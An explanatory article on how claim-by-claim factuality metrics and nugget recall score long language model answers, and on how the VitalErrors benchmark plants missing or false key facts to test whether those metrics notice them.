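# How Well Factuality Metrics Detect Important Errors in Long Language Model Answers

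## How long answers are scored claim by claim

Factuality metrics estimate how much of a text is true. Researchers apply them to the answers of large language models because those answers often run to several paragraphs and mix correct statements with invented ones. Most metrics for long answers split the answer into short statements, check each one against an outside source such as Wikipedia or a web search, and report the share that the source supports. Every statement counts equally, regardless of how much it matters to the person who asked.

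In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) use the question of how many planets the solar system has to illustrate the difficulty. They compare three long answers: one gives the number as eight, one lists the planets without giving the number, and one gives the number as nine.

Suppose the answer with the number eight contains 22 claims, all true. Wanner and colleagues counted about that many, on average, in long answers to questions with a single correct answer. The answer scores 22/22, or 100%. Deleting the claim about the number leaves 21 claims, all true, so the score is still 100%. Changing "eight" to "nine" leaves 21 of the 22 claims true, so the score falls to 95.5%. An answer that gave the right number but called Saturn the largest planet would also score 95.5%.

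### From an answer to a score

Checking a long answer starts with splitting it into individual claims, because a sentence is too large to score as one unit. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) examined biographies written by ChatGPT and found that sentences contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. They therefore scored "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Other papers call these subclaims or claims. A language model usually does the splitting, following a few worked examples in its instructions.

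Splitting an answer into separate claims removes context. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of "His notable film credits include The Game", a claim that one program extracted from a biography of Lanny Flaherty. Nobody can check it without knowing who "he" is. Many pipelines therefore use a model to replace pronouns and vague references with names, so that "it is the largest of them" becomes "Jupiter is the largest planet in the solar system". *TriQua* (2026) lists five later frameworks that extended FActScore to deal with lost context and related problems.

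The program then looks for evidence on each claim, either in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or through a live web search. This often takes many searches. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted between 36 and 104 searches per answer in earlier pipelines that handle claims one at a time. Between a quarter and two thirds of the links returned were repeats, since neighbouring claims are often about the same people and events.

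A verifier, usually another language model, reads the claim with its evidence and decides whether the evidence supports it. A claim can be unsupported without being false. When Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with search results, the results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. The results were inconclusive for the other 42%, mostly because they did not mention some part of the claim. Contradictions were so rare that the team merged them with the inconclusive cases into a single unsupported category. A claim can therefore lower a score because the search found too little evidence.

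The last step is an average. If an answer contains T claims and the evidence supports S of them, its factual precision is

P = S / T

One false claim lowers the score by 1/T, where T is the number of claims, wherever it appears and whatever it concerns. That is 4.5 percentage points in an answer of 22 claims and 2 points in an answer of 50. A wrong reply to the question itself therefore lowers the score less when the answer contains more claims. Min and colleagues explicitly assume that all claims have equal weight. They also assume that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, and that the source does not contradict itself. The reasons they list for testing on biographies concern only these last two assumptions.

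### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore established claim-by-claim scoring. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages, then paid freelancers about $4 per answer to split the answers into individual facts and check each one. The share of facts that were supported was 42.5% for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, 58.3% for ChatGPT, and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which searches the web before answering. Min and colleagues then built an automatic version in which language models split the answers and check the facts.

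SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, extended the method beyond biographies. It uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia for evidence, and adds the rewriting step and a relevance check that discards claims not worth verifying. Wei and colleagues also introduced a measure of recall, so that a very short answer could no longer earn a top score.

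Song and colleagues objected that both methods extract everything, including opinions, similes and hypothetical cases. For example, a sentence comparing the pigment betacyanin to a superhero's cape is neither true nor false, yet it would count against the answer. Their metric, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it. It also drops the separate rewriting step. Its extraction model reads each sentence along with the question, up to three sentences before it and one after, and writes claims that can be understood on their own.

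They also found that SAFE extracts near-duplicate claims, a fault that is relevant to the planets example. From one passage about a museum, it extracted "Longwood House is a place", "Longwood House is a Napoleonic Museum" and two other variants. Each near-duplicate increases T and so reduces the share of the score that depends on the fact the reader wanted.

VeriScore is still widely used. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, made it their primary metric on five sets of questions. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore as the standard for evaluating long answers, and used VeriScore to train and evaluate a model. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, used it to compare the long answers of models trained with five methods meant to improve factuality.

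### Recall at a fixed budget

Precision measures only whether the claims in an answer are correct, so an answer can score well while saying little or omitting the information most needed to answer the question. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is almost entirely accurate. It says that she lost her place in the line of succession but never explains how she regained it and became queen.

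Measuring that gap properly would take a list of the facts the answer ought to contain, and claim-by-claim checking produces no such list. SAFE and VeriScore use a number in its place. The evaluator fixes a budget K, the count of supported claims that earns full recall, and calculates

R = min(1, S / K)

The combined score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

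The score is zero if the evidence supports none of the claims. A harmonic mean stays low when either part is low, so neither a terse answer nor a long, careless one scores well. For VeriScore, Song and colleagues set K separately for each kind of task, using the median number of claims in the answers from all the models tested. Amatya and colleagues set K to 20 and 19 for their two sets of long-answer prompts.

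The planet answers score as follows, on the assumption that the verifier makes no mistakes.

| Answer | Supported / total claims | Precision | F1@20 | F1@40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says eight, all details right | 22 / 22 | 100% | 100% | 71.0% |
| Lists the planets, gives no number | 21 / 21 | 100% | 100% | 68.9% |
| Says nine | 21 / 22 | 95.5% | 97.7% | 67.7% |
| Says eight, calls Saturn the largest planet | 21 / 22 | 95.5% | 97.7% | 67.7% |

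Adding recall does not separate the answers, and at K = 20 it narrows the gap between "eight" and "nine". As long as S is no larger than K, the formula reduces to F1@K = 2S / (T + K), so turning one true claim into a false one lowers the score by 2 / (T + K), again regardless of which claim it is. Recall here only counts true claims, so another true statement about Neptune raises it as much as the correct number of planets does.

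The choice of K also changes scores substantially. *HalluLens* (2025) cites SAFE results in which GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models compared, 92.8, but scored only 73.5 at K = 64. Amatya and colleagues found that the budget, the source of evidence and the model acting as judge each changed results more than any of the five training methods they compared.

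### Nuggets: facts a good answer should contain

An older line of work does start from a list of required facts. It comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs for search and question-answering systems. Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* reports a pilot study for the 2003 question-answering track, with questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?". For each question, an assessor listed "information nuggets", facts that the assessor could judge as present or absent in a response. The assessor then marked as vital the nuggets that a good definition must include. Later papers call the rest "okay", meaning worth including but not required.

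The list for "Who is Christopher Reeve?" had six nuggets. Three were vital: his work as an actor, his accident, and his treatment. The others, including his autobiography and his activism, were not. One system's response matched two of the vital nuggets, so its recall was 2/3. Non-vital nuggets did not affect recall. *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2005) compared ten sets of labels and found that assessors do not always agree on which nuggets are vital.

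Measuring precision requires counting everything a response contains, and assessors found that count unworkable in a trial before the pilot. As an example of the difficulty, Voorhees asks how many concepts there are in a fragment about an actor who "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake" of a film. She used length instead, allowing a response 100 characters for each nugget it matched and reducing its precision if it ran longer. Claim-by-claim checking now depends on language models to do the counting that assessors gave up on.

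Language models can also write the nuggets. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) describe AutoNuggetizer in *The Great Nugget Recall*. They built it for a 2024 TREC track on systems that search a document collection before answering. It works in three stages, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o. First, the model builds a list of up to 30 nuggets, each 1 to 12 words long, from documents relevant to the question, revising the list as it goes. Next, it labels each nugget vital or okay, and the program keeps the 20 most important. Finally, the model compares the list with an answer by meaning rather than exact wording, and labels each nugget as fully supported, partly supported or not supported.

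One question in the track was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. For one answer, the model found full support for two vital nuggets: that the rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans, and that their involvement was crucial to the trade's scale. It found only partial support for a third vital nugget, the exchange of slaves for firearms, and none for a fourth, the waging of wars to capture more slaves. An okay nugget, on the growth of slavery within Africa, had partial support. Pradeep and colleagues calculate two main scores, and partial support counts as zero in both:

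All Strict = fully supported nuggets / all nuggets

Vital Strict = fully supported vital nuggets / all vital nuggets

On these five nuggets the answer would score 2/5 and 2/4.

Claims and nuggets are both short factual statements, but claims are taken from the answer, while nuggets are taken from the question and its source documents. Each new answer therefore yields a new set of claims, which are checked against outside evidence. The nuggets are the same for every answer, and each answer is checked to see whether it includes them. This check can reveal omissions that precision cannot detect, such as when an answer never mentions the number of planets and the list includes the nugget "there are eight planets."

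The weakness of nuggets is that matching them does not establish whether the rest of the answer is true. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024) state in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* that their scores do not account for hallucinations, the false statements that models invent. An answer that said "eight" and then invented a dozen moons would lose no points. An answer that said "nine" and one that gave no number would both be scored as missing one nugget. All Strict also weights nuggets equally, so with 12 nuggets, about the average that Wanner and colleagues report for single-answer questions, missing the number lowers the score by about 8 points.

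### Benchmarks, metrics and tests of metrics

A benchmark is a set of questions on which researchers compare language models, and a metric is a procedure that turns an answer into a score. Wei and colleagues released the benchmark LongFact together with the metric SAFE. Researchers can also use a benchmark with a different metric, as Chen and colleagues did when they applied VeriScore to LongFact and five other question sets. The name "FActScore" can be confusing because papers use it for both a metric and the biography prompts that came with it.

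A test of a metric measures how well the scoring procedure works, and the quality of the models is incidental. It requires answers with known faults, which either people have labelled or the tester has planted. Some tests cover only one step. Song and colleagues showed annotators the claims that SAFE and VeriScore had extracted from the same texts, and the annotators preferred VeriScore's list in 93% of judgements. That is good evidence about splitting, but not about whether the verifier recognises a false claim. Zheng and colleagues tested the verdicts, using answers with human-labelled claims. VeriScore accepted about half of the unsupported claims as supported, and SAFE about two thirds. An error lowers precision only if the verifier catches it, so "nine" in the planets example lowers precision by at most 4.5 points.

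Other tests compare averages, which can look much more accurate than the individual judgements behind them. The best automatic versions of FActScore came within two percentage points of the human score for each system. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately, but a smaller model combined with a second check often came closer to the human average, because the unsupported facts it wrongly accepted offset the supported facts it wrongly rejected.

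The nugget results have the same pattern. Pradeep and colleagues compared rankings by Vital Strict with rankings from nuggets that people had edited and matched. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orderings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.887 for rankings of whole systems and averaged 0.490 for rankings of answers to the same question. They conclude that the method can rank systems but is inadequate for diagnosing individual answers.

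None of these tests isolates the case of the planets, where one claim matters more than all the others. VitalErrors, from Wanner and colleagues, uses planted errors to isolate it. They call VitalErrors a benchmark, but it compares metrics rather than language models.

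## How VitalErrors plants key errors in answers from six sources

VitalErrors, which Wanner and colleagues introduced in October 2025, contains three long answers to each of 6,733 questions. GPT-4o wrote a normal answer to each question and then edited it in two ways. In the "missing" version it removed the information most needed to answer the question, and in the "wrong" version it made that information false. A metric sensitive to key errors should score both versions clearly lower than the normal answer.

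Researchers had tested metrics with planted errors before VitalErrors. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes GO FIGURE, a 2021 framework that put increasing numbers of errors into reference summaries and checked whether each metric's score fell accordingly. ROUGE, which measures word overlap, sometimes gave higher scores to summaries with more errors. VitalErrors targets one fact, chosen for its importance to the question, instead of varying the number of errors.

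### Open-ended and single-answer questions

The questions come from six existing datasets. Each dataset also supplies documents, which Wanner and colleagues use as evidence when checking claims.

| Source | Questions | Type | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore biographies | 500 | Open-ended | Requests for a biography of a named person | The person's Wikipedia page |
| WildHallucinations | 2,484 | Open-ended | Requests for information about a place or a cultural topic | Web pages found by search |
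| BRIGHT | 749 | Open-ended | Questions posted on StackExchange | Pages linked from good answers |
| HotpotQA | 1,000 | Single-answer | Questions that require facts from several documents | Supporting documents |
| Natural Questions | 1,000 | Single-answer | Real Google searches | Search results |
| TriviaQA | 1,000 | Single-answer | Trivia questions | Reference documents |

The largest source is *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), a test of language models built on 7,917 names of people, places, products and other things from a million real chatbot conversations. Because 52% of the names had no Wikipedia page, the team gathered evidence from the top ten Google results for each name. VitalErrors uses two of the 20 subject categories, geography and "culture and entertainment". Names in these categories include Nigeria, Chugach State Park, Super Mario Odyssey and the Dentaverse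 podcast.

*BRIGHT* (2024) tests search systems with questions for which finding the right document takes reasoning as well as matching words. VitalErrors uses 749 of its questions, which cover biology, earth science, economics, psychology, robotics, programming and sustainable living. Annotators gathered evidence by following links in accepted or high-quality StackExchange answers to the pages those answers relied on, according to *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026). The robotics questions average 819 tokens (words or pieces of words), and GPT-4o had to answer each one in a short paragraph.

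Key errors are easier to define for single-answer questions than for open-ended requests. A single-answer question asks for one piece of information, such as the number of planets, so a reader can check whether an edit removed or falsified it. For an open-ended request such as a biography, Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established whether the person's occupation, accomplishments or birthplace matters most, but GPT-4o still had to pick one of them to remove or falsify.

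The importance labels also reflect this difference. GPT-4o later labelled every claim as vital, okay or less important to the question. On average, it marked 11.3 of 29.0 claims as vital in normal answers to open-ended questions, but only 4.3 of 22.4 in normal answers to single-answer questions. Changing one vital claim therefore affects almost a quarter of the vital claims in a single-answer response, but less than a tenth of those in an open-ended one. Even if a metric weights importance perfectly, its score might change only slightly after the open-ended edit.

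The open-ended group is also less varied than its three sources suggest. Two thirds of its 3,733 questions come from WildHallucinations. These and the biography questions make up four fifths of the group, and they all ask for general information about a named person, place or thing. The remaining fifth come from BRIGHT and have a clearer aim. For example, someone who posts about a faulty robot usually wants that fault fixed. An average over all open-ended questions therefore mostly reflects the general requests, where the key information is hardest to identify.

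### One normal answer and two edited versions

GPT-4o wrote each normal answer from the question and a short instruction to reply in a paragraph. For the three single-answer sources, the instruction was "In a paragraph, could you answer:". Without such an instruction, GPT-4o would often answer a trivia question in a few words, with no surrounding detail that could hide a key error. Wanner and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much the model's wording varies from run to run, to a low 0.2 for both writing and editing.

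For each edit, GPT-4o received the question, the normal answer, an instruction and one worked example. It did not receive a reference answer or the evidence documents, so it had to identify the key information itself.

Wanner and colleagues told GPT-4o to produce the missing version by removing the most important information for answering the question, and set no limit on how much it could delete. For the wrong version, they told it to change the key information in one sentence so that the answer became incorrect, and to leave the rest unchanged. They added that this would most likely mean changing the first sentence.

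Both editing prompts give GPT-4o a worked example based on the question of whether water vapour or air is denser. The normal answer begins by stating that air is denser, then compares the molecular weights of nitrogen, oxygen and water, and ends by repeating that water vapour is less dense than air. The example of a missing version drops only the first sentence, so the last sentence still gives the correct answer. The example of a wrong version states that water vapour is denser but then gives the same explanation of why it is less dense, so it also still includes the correct answer.

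### The Geronimo answers

The same thing happened in an example answer that Wanner and colleagues print from the dataset. The question, from TriviaQA, asks which tribe Geronimo was a chief of. The normal answer has three sentences and opens by describing him as a prominent leader and medicine man of the Apache tribe, from the Bedonkohe band of the Chiricahua Apache. The rest explains that he was a respected warrior, not a hereditary chief, and that his resistance to US and Mexican forces made him a symbol of Native American defiance.

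For the version with missing information, GPT-4o deleted the opening sentence. The word "Apache" appears nowhere else, so this edit did remove the answer. It also removed mentions of Geronimo's band and his role as a medicine man, which the question did not ask about.

For the wrong version, GPT-4o replaced only the first "Apache" with "Sioux". The sentence now describes Geronimo as a medicine man of the Sioux tribe and, a few words later, as a member of a band of the Chiricahua Apache. Wanner and colleagues accept such contradictions in wrong versions. They argue that users pay most attention to the initial answer, which is now false, but offer no evidence about how people read such answers.

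The surviving "Apache" affects some metrics more than others. Claim-by-claim checking would find one false claim, about the Sioux, and one true claim, about the Chiricahua Apache. A nugget metric that checks for the fact that Geronimo was an Apache could reasonably find it in the text, and would then be scored as missing the error. A model that judges the whole answer can detect this error more easily than a consistent falsehood, because it can spot the contradiction without knowing anything about Geronimo.

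Other edits make several claims false at once. In an answer to a Natural Questions query about who wrote "I Wanna Dance with Somebody", GPT-4o replaced the songwriters George Merrill and Shannon Rubicam with Diane Warren and David Foster. It kept a statement, true of Merrill and Rubicam, that the duo performed together as the pop group Boy Meets Girl and wrote the song for Whitney Houston. If "the duo" now means Warren and Foster, at least five of the 23 claims in the wrong version are false. Precision would then fall by about 22 percentage points, compared with about 4 for a single false claim.

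### How many claims the edits remove

Wanner and colleagues describe the edited answers as minimally altered. That description fits the wrong versions, which contain almost exactly as many claims as the normal answers, but the missing versions are much shorter. The table gives the average number of claims per answer.

| Claims per answer | Normal | Missing | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open-ended, total** | 29.0 | 20.0 | 29.1 |
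| Vital | 11.3 | 8.1 | 11.7 |
| Okay | 11.4 | 7.6 | 11.0 |
| Less important | 6.3 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| **Single-answer, total** | 22.4 | 16.9 | 22.3 |
| Vital | 4.3 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Okay | 7.7 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Less important | 10.4 | 6.8 | 9.8 |

Deleting "the most important information" removed nine claims (31%) from the average open-ended answer and more than five (24%) from the average single-answer response. Most of these claims were not vital. Single-answer responses lost an average of 0.7 vital claims and 3.5 less important ones. Open-ended answers lost 28% of their vital claims and about a third of the claims in each of the other two groups, so the deletions did not fall more heavily on vital claims.

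These figures probably understate how many vital claims the edits removed, because GPT-4o labelled each version separately. For the song question, the normal answer has 22 claims, and only the two that name the songwriters are vital. The missing version has 13 claims. None is vital, but seven are "okay", including the song's 1987 release and its place at the top of the charts. GPT-4o had labelled all seven one level lower in the normal answer, which also named the songwriters. If this happens often, some of the claims labelled "vital" in the missing versions had a lower label in the normal answers.

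The shorter length makes a drop in recall hard to interpret. Suppose all the claims in an average open-ended answer are true and the evaluator sets the recall budget K at 40. Deleting one key claim would lower recall by 2.5 points. Deleting nine claims would lower it by 22.5 points, and most of that drop would occur even if all nine were trivial. Nugget recall has a similar problem when the deleted text contains other facts on the list. The wrong versions avoid this problem, so they better test whether a metric responds to the key fact itself.

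### Confounded causes

Every planted error is a key error, so even when a metric flags a wrong version, it may be responding to the error's importance or it may flag any false claim. The dataset includes errors like the one in the answer that gives nine planets, but none like the one in the answer that gets the number right and calls Saturn the largest planet. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a fourth version of each answer, with one error of similar size in a minor detail.

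Gharsallah and colleagues planted errors in a different way, but their data would not settle this either. They had a language model write four increasingly corrupted versions of each reference answer, mixing important and unimportant facts at every level. One of their questions asks whom the United States won its independence from. The mildest version changes the date of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776. Only the most corrupted version changes the answer itself, from British rule to Spanish rule, and by then many other details are also wrong. A falling score in that test could therefore reflect the amount of error, its importance, or both.

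Position is a second confounder in VitalErrors. The instruction points GPT-4o towards the first sentence, so the important errors are mostly also the early ones. A judge that read only the opening of each answer could do well on the wrong versions without knowing what the question needs, and the dataset cannot show how it would handle a correct opening followed by a false conclusion.

Another problem is that GPT-4o wrote the answers, chose what to falsify, split the answers into claims, labelled their importance, wrote the nuggets and judged whether the evidence supported each claim. If it tends to treat a person's occupation as the most important fact in a biography, it will often falsify the occupation when editing and label it as vital when scoring. A metric built on those labels will then look more accurate than it would with labels from readers who care more about something else. Wanner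 and colleagues write that they have no reason to expect different results from another model, but they did not try one. Amatya and colleagues found that the choice of judge had a strong effect, which is a reason to doubt that another model would give the same results.

### Errors in the unedited answers

The comparison also assumes that the normal answers are right, but nothing in the procedure ensures this. Wanner and colleagues do not report checking them against the reference answers that the trivia and search datasets provide. If GPT-4o gave the wrong tribe or songwriter, the "normal" version already contains a key error, and the editing model, which is given only that answer, may replace the error with another one or with the correct fact.

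It is unclear how often this happened. FActScore marked about one in six claims in the normal answers as unsupported, but an unsupported claim can still be true, because the evidence consists only of the documents that came with each question. Zhao and colleagues inspected the pages for 100 of their names and found that some were not directly relevant and others repeated the same information. For BRIGHT, the evidence is whatever a StackExchange contributor linked to, which may not cover what GPT-4o wrote. Some normal answers contain real errors, and others lose points for true statements that the documents do not mention. Both problems narrow the gap that a metric can detect between the normal and wrong versions.

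Planted errors may also be easier to find than the errors models make on their own. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) compares the two in long image captions, where a model must mark the exact words that are false. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.64 on planted errors and 0.10 on real ones, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07. The paper's explanation is that a planted error is a local change to clean text, whereas a real one is tied to how the model produced the whole passage. Marking words in captions is a different task from scoring answers, so these numbers do not transfer directly, but they suggest that success on VitalErrors would be weak evidence of success on real errors. Wanner and colleagues themselves caution that automated edits may not capture the full range of real errors.

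### Human checks and later use

Wanner and colleagues report no human check of the edits, such as reading a sample to count how many missing versions still contain the answer or how many wrong versions contradict themselves. The worked example about water vapour would fail such a check, so a fair number of the 13,466 edited answers would probably fail too.

Other teams have done this kind of checking on smaller datasets. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests models that judge AI research assistants, also used language models to plant errors, in 472 cases. Two annotators with graduate-level training then checked every pair of texts and confirmed that the edited text contained the intended error, that the original did not, and that the edit had caused no other major fault. Their agreement was high (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

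Gharsallah and colleagues had human experts corrupt the answers to 20 questions by hand. Two evaluators then compared 100 pairs of expert and machine versions without knowing which was which, and rated 85% of the pairs as ties. This gives some reassurance about using a language model to plant errors, though 20 questions is a small sample and their procedure was more controlled than a single prompt. They also note that people wrote every error in BUMP, a 2023 set of 889 summaries with one planted error each, because model-written errors turned out to be systematically different.

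Later papers have used the argument behind VitalErrors more than its data. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) cite Wanner and colleagues on the unequal importance of claims and build a recall metric that weights facts by importance. They test it on FActScore biographies and two other sets of prompts, without planted errors. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) also cite Wanner and colleagues for their importance weighting, but wrote their own questions and had people review them.

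Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) come closest to an outside assessment of VitalErrors in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. Comparing existing benchmarks, they point out that VitalErrors assigns importance automatically and on edited text, and limits the evidence to documents from its source datasets. They built a separate Japanese benchmark of 1,913 claims from unedited answers, and had three professional annotators label each claim's truth and its importance to the question.

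## What standard metrics register when the key fact is wrong or missing

Wanner and colleagues scored all three versions of each answer for precision with FActScore and for recall with All Strict, which counts only fully supported nuggets. The table gives the average scores in per cent.

| Metric | Questions | Normal | Missing | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (precision) | Open-ended | 83.62 | 83.58 | 78.84 |
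| FActScore (precision) | Single-answer | 82.58 | 82.75 | 76.63 |
| Nugget recall | Open-ended | 24.35 | 18.61 | 23.23 |
| Nugget recall | Single-answer | 27.71 | 19.13 | 23.49 |

Falsifying the key fact lowered precision by 4.8 points for open-ended questions and 6.0 points for single-answer ones, while deleting it made almost no difference. Nugget recall fell more when the fact was deleted (by 5.7 and 8.6 points, respectively) than when it was falsified (by 1.1 and 4.2 points). Responses edited to give the wrong answer to a trivia question or a Google search still averaged nearly 77% precision.

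### One false claim among many

When a metric weights all claims equally, one false claim among n lowers the score by 100/n percentage points, so a fall of roughly this size is expected. The average normal response to a single-answer question has 22.4 claims, so each claim accounts for 4.5 points, and the observed fall of 6.0 points is equivalent to about 1.3 claims. The average open-ended answer has 29.0 claims, so each accounts for 3.4 points, and the fall of 4.8 points is equivalent to about 1.4 claims.

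FActScore therefore detected the falsified facts, but counted them as only one or two claims among many. The drop in score was equivalent to nearly the same number of claims for both kinds of question, although a wrong answer to a trivia question makes the whole response useless and a wrong detail in a biography may not.

The figure of 1.3 is a net effect and does not measure how many claims each edit made false. Some edits made several claims false, as in the answer about the songwriters. Others may have left the score unchanged because the verifier accepted the false claim or had already rejected the true one.

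The effect varies widely because answers differ so much in length. Min and colleagues counted the claims in biographies written by a dozen language models from 2022 and 2023, and the average per biography ranged from about 17 to 61 depending on the model. Reports by AI research agents are longer still, and a single report can contain hundreds of checkable statements, according to *DeepFact* (2026). The table includes a 300-claim report as an illustration.

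| Answer | Claims | Fall in precision from one false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Biography by Alpaca 13B, a small open model | 16.6 | 6.0 points |
| VitalErrors, single-answer | 22.4 | 4.5 points |
| VitalErrors, open-ended | 29.0 | 3.4 points |
| Biography by ChatGPT | 37.0 | 2.7 points |
| Biography by GPT-4 | 60.8 | 1.6 points |
| Research report | 300 | 0.3 points |

If Alpaca 13B and GPT-4 both gave the wrong profession for the same person, the mistake would lower Alpaca's score by more than three times as many points as GPT-4's.

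In VitalErrors, the claims around the false one stay true because GPT-4o had instructions to leave the rest of the answer unchanged. A model that makes such a mistake itself might build further errors on it, which would lower the score more. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* with biographies by GPT-4o. They falsified details in the first sentence, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had GPT-4o write the rest from either the true or the false opening.

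The precision of the first sentence fell from 97.1% to 83.0%, while that of the second fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. Precision across all the text after the first sentence rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. That text contained about 60 claims, so if the first sentence contains four, the precision of the whole biography falls by only about half a point. The experiment does not test importance, because a date of birth is not the key fact about an actor. But it shows that GPT-4o keeps producing mostly true statements after a false opening, so the dilution in VitalErrors does not come only from the editing.

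Length also affects precision in unaltered answers. When the same team asked GPT-4o for biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500 words, mainly because the model ran out of facts it could state reliably. This four-point drop is almost as large as the drop from a planted key error in VitalErrors. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and verifiers, but a slightly lower score could result from either a wrong answer or just a longer one.

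### Why precision misses a deleted answer

Suppose an answer has T claims, of which the evidence supports S, and an edit deletes d claims, of which the evidence supported s. The new precision is

P = (S − s) / (T − d)

This equals the old precision, S / T, whenever the evidence supports the same share of the deleted claims as of the whole answer. That appears to be roughly what happened, based on multiplying the average scores by the average claim counts. The single-answer edits removed about 5.5 claims, of which the evidence supported about 4.5, or 82%. The open-ended edits removed about 9.1, of which it supported about 7.6, or 84%. Both shares are close to the precision of the normal answers.

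Deleting claims raises precision if those claims are less reliable than the rest. An answer with 18 supported claims out of 22 scores 81.8%. If the claim that answers the question is one of the four unsupported ones, deleting it raises the score to 85.7%. A model can therefore improve its precision by leaving out the claim that answers the question when its confidence in that claim is low. The rise of 0.17 points for single-answer questions in VitalErrors is too small to show that this happened there.

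### Why recall reacts more to omissions

Nugget recall was low even for normal answers because the nuggets come from the source documents, which cover far more than one paragraph can. The average open-ended question has 24.2 nuggets, and a normal answer fully supported about six of them. The average single-answer question has 12.1, and a normal answer supported between three and four.

Converting the falls in recall into nuggets makes the two edits easier to compare.

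| Average nuggets lost | Missing | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Single-answer | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Deleting text removes every nugget it matched, including any unrelated to the key fact. Falsifying a sentence changes little of its wording, and the other sentences still match the same nuggets.

If the normal answer contained the key nugget and the edit falsified it, a single-answer response should lose at least one nugget, but the average loss was only half of one. The normal answer may not have fully matched the key nugget, or the nugget list may not have included it. The correct fact may also survive elsewhere in the text, like the second "Apache" in the answer about Geronimo. Or GPT-4o may have matched a nugget to a sentence on the same subject that contradicts the nugget. Wanner and colleagues do not measure how much each of these contributed.

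### Precision by claim position

Wanner and colleagues also plot how precision changes over the course of an answer. For each n, they average the precision of the first n claims across answers. Precision stays high throughout for the normal and missing versions. For the wrong versions, it starts at around 60% and climbs as true background claims accumulate.

The answer that credits "I Wanna Dance with Somebody" to Diane Warren and David Foster follows this pattern. Its first claim, that the title is the name of a song, is true. The next two name the wrong songwriters, so precision after three claims is 33%. Later claims about the album, the tempo and Whitney Houston's voice are mostly true, and by the 23rd claim precision could be as high as 78%. Many answers open with a harmless claim, as this one does, so the average for the wrong versions dips slightly between the first claim and the second.

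A simple calculation gives a similar curve. If an edit adds 1.3 false claims near the beginning, the loss is about 27 points after five claims, 13 after ten and 6 after 22.

The low start is partly a result of the instruction that pointed GPT-4o to the first sentence, so it may not justify giving early claims more weight. Errors that models make on their own tend to come later. Min and colleagues found that precision was markedly lower towards the end of biographies by all three systems they studied. They suggest that facts such as nationality and profession, which usually come first, appear more often in training data. A metric that favoured early claims could therefore miss many ordinary errors.

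### Average scores and individual answers

The average falls in score do not show how often a metric detects a key error. An average fall of 6 points could mean that every wrong version scored 6 points lower than its normal version, or that a quarter of them scored 24 points lower and the rest scored the same. The score fell by about 22 points in the songwriters example, so some edits have much larger effects than others. Wanner and colleagues do not report how often the normal version outscored the wrong one, although their dataset contains the pairs needed to calculate it.

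Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, report this kind of result for medical answers. They planted one clinical error in each answer, such as a wrong dose, and scored the original and the altered version separately. They then counted how often the original scored higher, how often the two tied and how often the altered version scored higher. A measure called paired AUROC combines the counts:

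paired AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) / pairs

A score of 1 means the original always wins, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. HealthBench is a set of medical questions for which doctors wrote the scoring criteria. Those criteria scored 0.599, and ties were the most common outcome.

The team then applied a simplified version of SAFE to 380 pairs that the criteria had scored as ties. SAFE extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and flagged 87.5% of those claims as unsupported, so it caught about 78% of the planted errors. This suggests that claim-by-claim checking can find an important error even when the final average hardly changes. However, SAFE also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, so a flag alone was weak evidence that an answer contained the planted error. Nobody checked whether the flags in the original answers marked real errors.

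VitalErrors has the same problem. The verifier rejects about 3.9 claims in a normal response to a single-answer question and about 5.2 in a wrong version. Outside a test, a reader has only one version. Five rejected claims could include the answer to the question, or could all be details that the source documents do not mention.

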